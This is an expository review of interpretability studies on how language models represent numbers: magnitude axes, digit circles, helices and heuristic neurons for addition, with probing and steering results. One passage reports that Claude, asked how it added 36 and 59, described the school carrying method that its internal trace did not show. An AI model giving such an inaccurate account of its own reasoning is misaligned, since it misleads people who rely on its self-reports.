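Several quantities rise with a number, including its rank and its logarithm, and any such quantity will fit a line of numbers to some extent. From 1 to 9, value and rank are identical, and both correlate with the logarithm at about .95, so an experiment on single digits has little power to distinguish the three.

A wider range of numbers helps separate the logarithm from value, but not from rank. Across Cacioli's 26 numbers, value and logarithm correlate at about .76, low enough to separate them. But he chose numbers that spread out as they grow, so rank in his list correlates with logarithm at about .99. For example, 1 and 2 are adjacent in the list, as are 90 and 100, and 700 and 1,000. The groups in AlQuabeh and colleagues have a similar problem, since group order, logarithm and number of digits all increase nearly together.

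The model processed Cacioli's numbers one at a time, so it had no information about their ranks in his list. But it might space the numbers that people often write at equal steps along a line. These include 100, 150, 200 and 300 but not 137 or 264, so such a line would look logarithmic when tested on round numbers. A better list would include a run of consecutive numbers, such as 100 to 130, because a logarithmic line would squeeze that run into a short stretch and a line with one step per number would not.

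### One line, or many

The evidence so far comes from numbers in one kind of sentence. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, compared the numbers 1 to 9 across tasks. In their sentences, a number could be, for example, a count of apples, the result of an addition, the larger of two numbers, the successor of another number or an example of an odd number. They tested the older models BERT and GPT-2, as well as Qwen 2.5 and a version of it trained further on mathematics.

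In most tasks, the numbers were arranged in roughly the same way, with close numbers represented more similarly than distant ones. When Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled the arrangement from one task to fit another, the remaining mismatch averaged about 0.010. When they shuffled the numbers first, it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273. In the mathematical Qwen model, however, the arrangements lay in different subspaces, and the main directions for one task usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another. Linear transformations could still align most pairs of tasks closely, with correlations of .80 to .90.

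On this evidence, 3 has a different place in the model for each task, but its position relative to 2 and 4 stays the same. The path hypothesis can accommodate this because the numbers keep their order across tasks. But the hypothesis becomes harder to test, since a probe trained on one task may fail on another. Also, with only nine numbers, a linear transformation has a lot of freedom to align them.

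The same study found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the magnitude axis, at 88.8 degrees. This is unsurprising, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. Still, it shows that a researcher could move a number along the axis without pushing it towards odd or even.

Probes trained on one number format are much less accurate on another. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained probes on ordinary numerals such as 570 and on scientific notation such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both formats in Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of the value with an *R*² above .998. A probe trained only on ordinary numerals dropped to .56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation dropped to .34 on ordinary numerals.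 The two formats share a magnitude axis in the sense that one direction works for both, but a probe trained on a single format may not find it.

The line is also much less clear in real text. On numbers from scientific papers, Yuchi and colleagues obtained an *R*² of .51, and half the readings were off by more than 19%. They suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) sorted numbers from web pages by order of magnitude and averaged the hidden states for each order in two Gemma models and a small Qwen model. The averages needed four or five principal components to capture 90% of their variation, and plotting them showed no clear progression from small to large. Probes still recovered some information about size, with an *R*² of .54 to .69 on new numbers.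 The difference from Cacioli's result may come from the text as much as from the models, because he held the sentences fixed, while web pages mix years, prices and page numbers.

Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter standard in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, a short student paper at the AAAI conference. They tested commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a whole piece of text into one vector. They reasoned that if the models represented a number only as a place on a line, the first principal component should explain nearly all the variance. It never explained more than 44%, and often less than 20%, even though linear probes could recover positive decimals with an *R*² of at least .95.

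Their standard is too strict for the path hypothesis, since a vector may record a number's digits and length as well as its place. The result for negative numbers is more damaging. When the team mixed positive and negative integers, the first component mainly separated the two signs, and size appeared in later components. A code that stores sign and size separately lacks the route through zero that a number line has, where −1 and 1 are on either side of zero and someone who walks five steps back from 3 passes through zero to −2.

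### How the axis does on the four tests

The axis passes the test of order more clearly than the others, at least in simple, uniform sentences. It is less clear which layers show the best order. *Do Large Language Models Perceive Orderly Number Concepts as Humans?* reports the most orderly arrangement in the early layers, followed by a decline in two phases, whereas Zhu and colleagues got their best readings from the middle layers and Cacioli saw the clearest geometry in the later ones. These findings could all be right, because the three studies measured different things.

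The axis does not place numbers at equal distances for equal differences, but it comes much closer to equal distances for equal ratios, subject to the doubts about rank and length.

The best evidence that models use the axis comes from experiments that push a hidden state along it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) did this with facts that have numerical answers. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 questions such as when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and used partial least squares to find directions that predicted the answer from the hidden state at the name. Seven directions together predicted birth years with an *R*² of .91.

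They then pushed the state along one direction at a time. The unedited model correctly gave Popper's birth year as 1902. Increasingly strong pushes along one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012, and pushes the other way gave 1882 and then 1880. Other directions worked less well, and one produced 1887, then 1619, then 1888 as the backward push grew. Across 100 people whom the team had not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between push and answer was .84.

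The answers moved in the right order but by uneven amounts, staying at one year over several steps and then jumping. The smallest push towards a larger population changed the answer for Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 10 million, and stronger pushes raised it to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. The directions were also not specific to one property. Pushing on birth year also changed death year, with a correlation of .68, which is partly reasonable because people live for a limited time. But pushes often changed unrelated properties too, and Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some directions encode small and large in general, which the model converts into years or inhabitants depending on the question.

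Steering gives a similar result for addition. Zhu and colleagues found the direction that predicted Mistral's answer to an addition question and pushed the last token's state along it in six consecutive layers. The model gave a larger answer in up to 73% of cases. For 2936 + 3519, it wrote 12515 instead of 6455. Because any larger number counted as a success, the experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that position along it determines the answer. A stricter test would check whether equal pushes multiply all answers by the same factor, as they should if the line is logarithmic.

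Cacioli tested whether models use the axis to compare quantities. His registered version failed because the comparisons were so easy that the models got at least 97% right, which left little room for a push along the axis to change their answers. He then tried harder questions, such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight. In Llama's layer 5, where the geometry was weak, pushing along the axis changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as pushing in random directions. In layer 23, where the geometry was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Mistral showed a smaller contrast, with ratios of 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one.

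A shift of 2.8 points is small, possibly because a late layer uses size in a more complicated way that a push along one straight direction would miss. The push may also have come too late. Zhu and colleagues replaced whole hidden states at the digits of a number, which changed the sum a great deal before layer 14 and hardly at all after layer 20. By then the model had apparently already extracted the information it used from those tokens, so changing a well-ordered line that remained there would have little effect. Under either explanation, the layer that most closely resembles a number line may not be the one that most affects the answer.

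None of these studies directly tests whether models calculate by moving along the line. Moving a fixed distance along a logarithmic line multiplies a number instead of adding to it, so models that calculated this way should find multiplication easy and addition hard. But Mistral solved most sums of two four-digit numbers, while the models in that study got almost no five-digit multiplications right.

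The effect of individual digits on the sum supports the same conclusion. In the problem 5678 + 1234 = 6912, Zhu and colleagues replaced the hidden state at the 7 with the state from the same position in 9999. A probe at that position reads the number so far, which is 567 in the original and 999 in the replacement, so a model that used this value should have changed its answer by thousands. The answer rose by only 20, to 6932, which is the same change as replacing the 7 with a 9 and keeping the other digits.

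## Digits as positions on circles

A magnitude axis records a number's approximate size but not its digits, so it can't explain why the answer to 5678 + 1234 changed as if a single digit had changed. Several teams have found that language models also represent numbers as points on circles, and that this second structure does encode the digits.

### Waves and circles

A periodic feature, or Fourier feature, is a pair of directions in the hidden state along which the number *n* has the coordinates

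cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*),

where *T* is the period. Each coordinate rises and falls like a wave as *n* grows. Together, they place *n* on a circle at an angle of 360*n*/*T* degrees. Every step from one number to the next turns the position by 360/*T* degrees, and after *T* steps it is back where it started. The circle therefore records the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*. The table gives the angles of three numbers on four circles.

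| Period | What it records | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Odd or even | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | Remainder after dividing by 5 | 144° | 216° | 144° |
| 10 | Last digit | 252° | 288° | 252° |
| 100 | Last two digits | 133.2° | 136.8° | 169.2° |

On the period-10 circle, 37 and 47 are in the same place, while 38 is 36 degrees away. On the period-100 circle, 38 is only 3.6 degrees from 37, while 47 is 36 degrees away. The numbers 37 and 137 coincide on all four circles, so a model would need a circle with a longer period to tell them apart.

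On a path ordered by size, 38 lies between 37 and 47. It can't on the period-10 circle, where 37 and 47 are the same point. Adding a period-100 circle separates them, but the distance between two points still doesn't match the difference between their numbers. If a hidden state contained only these two circles, each with a radius of one, the straight-line distance would be 0.621 from 37 to 38 and very slightly less, 0.618, from 37 to 47. The numbers from 0 to 99 would still lie in order along a curve, but the curve would coil, with each turn passing close to the next.

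### Reading a number digit by digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for a separate circle for each digit position (ones, tens and so on). They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers from 1 to 2,000, one at a time, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For each position they trained a circular probe, a linear function that turns the hidden state into a point on a plane. The training target for digit *d* was the point at 36*d* degrees, so the angle of the probe's output gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on the other 200, counting a number as correct only if every digit was right.

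They then wrote the same numbers in other bases and repeated the procedure. In base 2000, each number below 2,000 is a single digit, so the probe has to read the whole value from one circle. The table shows average accuracy from layer 3 onwards for some of the bases.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
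| 2000 | 0% | 0% |

In the best layer, the base-10 probes were right on 96% of the numbers for Llama and all of them for Mistral. The number of digits doesn't explain the advantage of base 10, because base 9 also needs up to four. Base 5 probably does well because 125 divides 1,000, so the last three decimal digits determine the last three digits in base 5.

Mistral processes numbers one digit at a time, so it would be natural for it to represent the digits separately. Separate digits are more surprising in Llama, which has one token for each number up to 999, because nothing about the token for 375 shows that it contains a 3, a 7 and a 5. Without further training, the probes also decoded the number words "zero" to "fifty" with 68.6% accuracy in Llama's best layer, so the digits they detect don't depend only on spelling.

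The failure in base 2000 rules out reading a number's exact value from one circle, but not reading an approximate value. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18 degrees apart, and a probe that was always wrong by three would score zero.

A circular probe can also succeed when the model doesn't arrange digits in a circle. Suppose a model stored the ten digits as ten unrelated directions. A linear function could map them to ten points around a circle, and the probe would read every digit perfectly. Its success shows that the model represents the digits, but not how it arranges them.

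Levy and Geva found linear probes less effective than circular ones, which is better evidence for a circle. If the model represented digits as ten unrelated directions, a linear probe should do just as well, but it has trouble with a circle because 9 is next to 0. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for three-digit arithmetic, where linear probes performed poorly. Levy and Geva also averaged Llama's hidden states for all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages formed a circular pattern when plotted with principal component analysis.

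It is harder to tell whether the model has a circle for the tens digit or a period-100 circle for the whole number. The numbers from 30 to 39 would all be at 108 degrees on a tens-digit circle, but would spread from 108 to 140.4 degrees on a period-100 circle. If the probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, though, every number is closest to the position of its own tens digit, so the probe would read the tens digit correctly from either structure.

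### Turning a digit halfway round

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva changed a digit's position on its circle. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with the first number. At layer 3, they reversed the signs of the hidden state's two coordinates on one digit's circle, which moves the digit half a turn. This should add 5 to that digit, wrapping around after 9, and leave the others alone, so changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. They tried this on every digit of every number from 0 to 999.

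| Digit edited | Exactly the predicted number | Close to the predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

Roughly, an answer counts as "close" if its error is no larger than a change of one in the edited digit, which allows an error of up to 100 for the hundreds digit but only 1 for the units digit. For comparison, moving the hidden state along a linear direction towards a specific number produced exactly that number less than 1% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess.

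The edits therefore had the predicted effect far more often than chance, but they usually failed. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may keep other copies of the number, or that some of the information had moved on before layer 3. The edits were also very large. After reversing the coordinates, the researchers multiplied them by 19, the largest factor at which the model still wrote numbers. Edits this large may create states that no ordinary text would produce.

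A half turn is also a limited test of whether digits lie on a circle. It checks that 2 is opposite 7, but not that 3 comes between 2 and 4. A stricter experiment would turn the digit by 36 degrees, then 72, then 108, and check that it rose by one each time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes closer by steering towards chosen numbers. It describes probes trained on addition problems in a Llama model to find features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing these features at layer 18 to encode a target number also steered the model's answers to questions about hours, months and weekdays. The probes had not been trained on those questions, so the model probably uses these features.

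### Wrong answers that share digits with the right one

Levy and Geva first tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If it added approximate values, most of its wrong answers should instead be close to the right one. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last. GPT-4o made the same kind of error when adding fifteen numbers.

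Llama showed a similar pattern when comparing numbers. Levy and Geva asked it which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. Llama did slightly worse on the pairs that were furthest apart, whereas people find numbers easier to compare the further apart they are.

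A digit code could produce both patterns because of how it handles noise. In a code for the whole value, an error of 1% turns 120 into about 121. On a digit circle, neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart, so a model could correct any error below 18 degrees by rounding to the nearest digit. A larger error would change the digit, and if it were the hundreds digit, the number would be wrong by at least 100. Levy and Geva suggest that this tolerance for small errors may be one reason models learn such codes.

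However, a system that adds in columns and fails to carry will also be wrong by exactly 10 or 100, no matter how it represents digits. The addition errors are good evidence that the model works on digits separately, and against the idea that it adds by moving along a magnitude axis, but they are weaker evidence that the digits lie on circles.

### Reading exact values from waves

The linear probes that Zhu and colleagues trained came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argue that this inaccuracy came from the probes, not from imprecise representations in the models. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. They probed the embeddings, the stored vectors that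 the model looks up before its first layer.

Each model has only one embedding for each number, so testing a probe on 42 means leaving 42 out of its training. The team therefore built a probe that could decode numbers it hadn't been trained on. It reduces the embedding to 100 values, compares them with a code for every candidate from 0 to 999, and picks the best match. Each code is made from sines and cosines with many different periods. The team compared this probe with two linear probes, one for the number's value and one for its logarithm, and with a probe that used binary digits instead of sines and cosines.

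The wave probe was consistently the most accurate and was nearly perfect in most of the models. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has a billion parameters, it got only four of the thousand numbers wrong: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Accuracy fell to zero when the team used random vectors or shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so the probe's flexibility can't explain its success. The choice of code also mattered, since the binary probe had the same design but a different code and did worse.

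Kadlčík and colleagues then adjusted the four misread embeddings until the wave probe decoded them correctly. The model's error rate on problems involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This suggests that the wave structure affects arithmetic, but the evidence comes from four numbers in one small model, and most of the errors remained.

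The team also counted how many arithmetic errors involved a misread number. For addition, the share ranged from 1% to 41% across six models, but these figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often misread numbers appeared in the problems. That rate can be calculated for the small Llama model, where the only misread number that could appear in an addition problem was 4. It is in about 0.4% of the possible problems but was in 4.6% of the errors. In subtraction, misread numbers appear in about 0.6% of the problems and were in 0.4% of the errors. So in this model, misread numbers are linked to errors in addition but not in subtraction.

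One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. Its embeddings showed little regularity, and the wave probe read them poorly. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, and it beat most of the other models on addition. It may build periodic features in later layers, but it evidently doesn't need regular waves in its embeddings. Training also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that a circular probe could read the last digit with 84% accuracy from the embeddings of a model trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11% accuracy, about chance, when the training sums had three digits.

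### Similar waves in different models

Many of the same researchers later studied whether different models represent numbers in the same way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026) compared the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. For every pair of models, the similarities between numbers matched more closely than the similarities between randomly sampled other tokens. The team also broke the embeddings down into waves and ranked the frequencies by strength. All eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies for numbers, but their strongest frequencies for other tokens did not match in this way.

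The researchers chose the figure of 63 because it was the largest number at which the agreement was perfect, so it needs some care. They also describe the codes as "broadly interchangeable", but across models they show only that the structures match, not that one model could work with another's embeddings. The evidence for interchangeable codes is stronger within a model, where probes trained on all layers but one could read the remaining layer with nearly 100% accuracy, apart from the first and last layers.

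These later experiments used a stricter probe, in which each feature must be a single sine wave. Štefánik and colleagues tested it on numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems. It usually read more than 90% of them exactly, whereas Yuchi and colleagues had found the magnitude axis hard to read in scientific papers. The wave probe only had to choose among the whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the two results are not directly comparable. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did much worse on ordinary text.

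Štefánik and colleagues also tried the probe on other ordered items, training it on all but one and testing it on the one left out. In each of six models, it identified 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months. It identified only 5 to 8 of the words "one" to "ten", depending on the model. Among the weekdays and months, it always missed the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead, so they attribute the errors to the probe rather than the models. The results show that a missing item can often be located from the others, but not necessarily that the items form a closed circle, since an item on any smooth curve might be found in the same way.

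Finally, the team claims that strengthening the waves reduces arithmetic errors. For each number from 0 to 999, they constructed a vector that their probes would read as that number. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they blended the vector for the correct answer into its hidden state. With the best layer and blend, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

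A vector designed so that a wave probe reads it as 56 can lead the model to write 56, which is evidence that the model uses something the probe reads. This is not a way to make a model better at arithmetic, because the researchers had to know the right answer to insert it. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of a clearer wave from the benefit of being given the answer.

In a second experiment, which needed no answers, the team looked for layers after which the probe could no longer read a correct result it could read before, and removed one of them. In one case this raised a model's multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. But removing other layers didn't always help, and the researchers acknowledge that the method has limited use.

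### Circles alongside the magnitude axis

Levy and Geva present digit circles as an alternative to a code for value, though they accept that a model may have several codes at once. The two can complement each other, because a magnitude axis can give a number's approximate size while a period-10 circle gives its last digit. Suppose the axis indicates that a number is about 40, give or take 4, which leaves nine whole numbers. If the circle indicates that the number ends in 7, it must be 37.

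The magnitude axis may itself be one of the waves. A wave with a period of 4,000 completes only a quarter of a turn between 0 and 1,000, so its sine rises throughout that range and puts the numbers in order of size. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which slow waves of this kind carried the approximate size of an answer and faster ones carried remainders. A wave probe can use slow waves as well as fast ones, so its success is not evidence against a magnitude axis.

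Engineers have also combined circles with magnitude in number encoders designed by hand. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes an encoder with circles whose periods are powers of ten, plus separate terms for the number's logarithm and sign. This shows that both kinds of information fit easily into one vector, though it doesn't show what models learn for themselves.

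Of the four tests, the circles do best on use. Editing them changes answers in the predicted direction and produces the exact number far more often than editing along a line, though it still misses most of the time. On order, each circle recovers the sequence of digits but not the sequence of numbers, because 40 has the same position as 30. A full set of circles identifies every number, but a written numeral does too without being a position on a path. The circles fail the spacing test outright, since 37 can be as close to 47 as to 38.

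None of these experiments tests motion directly, although a circle is well suited to it. Adding 4 always moves a number 144 degrees around the period-10 circle, while on a logarithmic line the size of the shift depends on the starting number. From 37, this rotation leads to the position for numbers ending in 1, which is correct for 41. But the rotation by itself doesn't carry the 1 into the tens, so a model that adds this way needs something else to tell 41 from 31.

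## Addition: moving along a helix, or combining shortcuts

A period-10 circle can't distinguish 41 from 31, but a magnitude axis could, so a model might add by using both. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three models do this. They describe each number as a point on a helix, which combines a magnitude axis with circles, and say that the models add two numbers by adding their angles. Other researchers who studied some of the same models describe the models' addition as many small rules with no overall method.

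### A line combined with four circles

The three models are GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each reads any number from 0 to 99 as one token and can write the sum of any two as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested each model on all 10,000 such sums. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the detailed work concerns GPT-J, whose internal steps are simpler than Llama's.

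After GPT-J's first layer, the first principal component of the number states rises in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99, then jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. The states also contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 wave drops out of the analysis when the researchers add a single number to their list of 360, but later tests suggested that the model uses it. The researchers also included a period of 100, partly because that wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

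The helix describes the hidden state for a number *a* as

*h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*),

where *B*(*a*) is a list of nine values: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a table of weights that turns those nine values into a full hidden state. With a single circle, the points would wind along an ordinary helix, like a spring, because each number is a little further along the line and a little further round. Four circles sharing one line make what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

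To find *C*, they reduced the hidden states to their first 100 principal components and used linear regression. Because the same *C* applies to every number, the formula also predicts the states of numbers left out of the fit. In one check, they fitted a helix with only the period-100 circle to the numbers that don't end in 3. The states for 3, 13, 23 and so on fell roughly where the curve predicted, with 93 between 89 and 95.

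### Does the model use the helix?

To find out, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the helix into GPT-J. If the model is reading 12 + 59, for example, they replace the hidden state at 12 with the helix's reconstruction of the state for 36, and measure how much the logit for 95 rises. (A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.) If the nine values contain what the model needs, the logit should rise about as much as with the real state for 36.

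They compared the helix with three other reconstructions: the first nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a polynomial in *a* with nine terms. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J at the best layer for each method.

| Task | Real state | Helix | Principal components | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 |
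| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 |
| *a* divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix achieved 86% of the effect of the real state, compared with 74% for the principal components. The principal components are a demanding comparison because they can use whichever nine directions vary most, while the helix has to follow a fixed formula. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions from the hidden state impaired addition about as much as removing the whole state.

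The helix does worse than principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. The last result is surprising because the answer is just *a*. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that numbers may have further structure that the helix doesn't capture, but they remain confident that the models use the helix for addition.

Adding the line to the circles raises the score only slightly here, from 6.83 to 7.21, partly because the period-100 circle already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own place. The line is more useful for representing the answer, which can be as large as 198.

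### Adding 36 and 59 as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark call the proposed method the Clock algorithm. The name comes from earlier work on small networks that learned modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number has an angle on each circle, and the method adds two numbers' angles to get the angle of their sum, dropping any full turns.

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Total | Meaning |
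|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The model could get 95 from the period-100 circle alone if it could read it precisely, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 2 degrees would give 94 or 96. The period-10 circle reduces the precision needed by giving the last digit, 5. The nearest alternatives are then 85 and 105, each 36 degrees from 95 on the period-100 circle, so the model can misread that circle by almost 18 degrees and still get 95.

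The period-100 circle represents the whole of 36 and the whole of 59, not just their tens digits, so addition needs no separate carrying step. But all four circles repeat after 100, so only the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

A model can't add angles just by adding hidden states. On the period-10 circle, adding the coordinates of the points at 216 and 324 degrees gives a point in the direction of 270 degrees, halfway between them, when the correct direction is 180. The model needs to multiply coordinates, as in

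cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

or do something equivalent. In GPT-J, this would be a job for each layer's second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which contains thousands of simple units called neurons. The attention step before it has 16 parts, called heads.

Kantamneni and Tegmark divide GPT-J's work into four stages, numbering its 28 layers from 0 to 27.

1. The model represents the two numbers as helices at their own tokens.
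2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from some attention heads, produce a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

Patching supports much of this account. Twenty of GPT-J's 448 attention heads produced about 84% of the effect of all 448. Of these twenty, eleven mainly carried the operands' helices, five carried the sum's, and four carried a mixture. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled a helix for the sum. At some layers, the nine values for that helix reproduced the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with formulas built from the same periods preserved roughly 75% of those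 neurons' performance.

The evidence is weakest for the third stage, where the addition happens. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the one above, but they could not isolate the calculation. Small networks trained on modular addition sometimes use a different method, called the Pizza algorithm, so finding circles in a model doesn't show how it combines them. The account also fits Llama less well, because the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in that model. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method.

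Patches at different tokens also support different conclusions. Inserting a helix for 95 at the equals sign shows that the later layers can read an answer from it, but the researchers have already calculated the sum. Inserting a helix for 36 at the first number is a better test of addition, since the model still has to combine it with 59.

A model could in principle add along a straight line, without using angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number states. It fit closely (*R*² = .997). They then added pairs of positions on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that even a close linear fit can be too imprecise for exact addition.

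### Approximate size and last digit

A year earlier, Zhou, Fu and colleagues had found a similar division between size and remainder (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They then measured how each layer's attention and MLP steps changed the scores of the possible answers.

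For 15 + 93, some steps in the model's computation gave higher scores to numbers near 108, while others gave higher scores to all even numbers or all numbers ending in 8. Plotted against the possible answers, the scores form a slow wave in the first case and a fast wave in the second. The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out one kind of wave at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

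| Where they removed the waves | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention steps | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors were as predicted. Without slow waves in the MLPs, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention steps, answers were off by less than 6. The same network trained on addition from scratch learned no strong fast waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

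These experiments support the idea that exact addition needs both an approximate size and a remainder. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remainders mainly to attention, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock account attributes most of the addition to MLPs. Both could be right about their own models, particularly as the GPT-2 model had special training, but then we can't assume that other models divide the computation between attention and MLPs in the same way.

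In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable replacement for parts of the model. The replacement breaks the model's activity into features that respond to recognisable patterns, and the researchers traced how these features affect one another. They found two routes. One combined the numbers' rough sizes to estimate the sum at about 92. The other used their last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results identify 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

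The second route looks more like a memorised addition table than a rotation. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 can favour answers ending in 5 without using the fact that 6 lies between 5 and 7. A complete set of such features would give the same last digits as the period-10 circle, so we can't tell from correct answers which one the model uses.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The trace did not show these steps. Claude had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, separately from learning to add. For the same reason, a model's description of itself as moving along a number line would be poor evidence that it does so. The trace is also imperfect evidence, because it describes a replacement model that only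 approximates the original, and Lindsey and colleagues found such traces satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Shortcuts in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) offer the main rival to the Clock account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of some answers. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied, and two versions of Llama 3.

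In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the answer can be read at the last token from about layer 16 onward. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One in layer 24, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and so helped with 226 − 68 = 158. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. A few such rules can together identify a number. If one rule boosts sums from 90 to 99, another boosts odd sums and a third boosts multiples of 5, only 95 is boosted by all three.

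Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to assign 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. The figure depends on generous criteria. The researchers chose the types after looking at the neurons' patterns, required an overlap of only about 60% for a match, and allowed a neuron to belong to several types.

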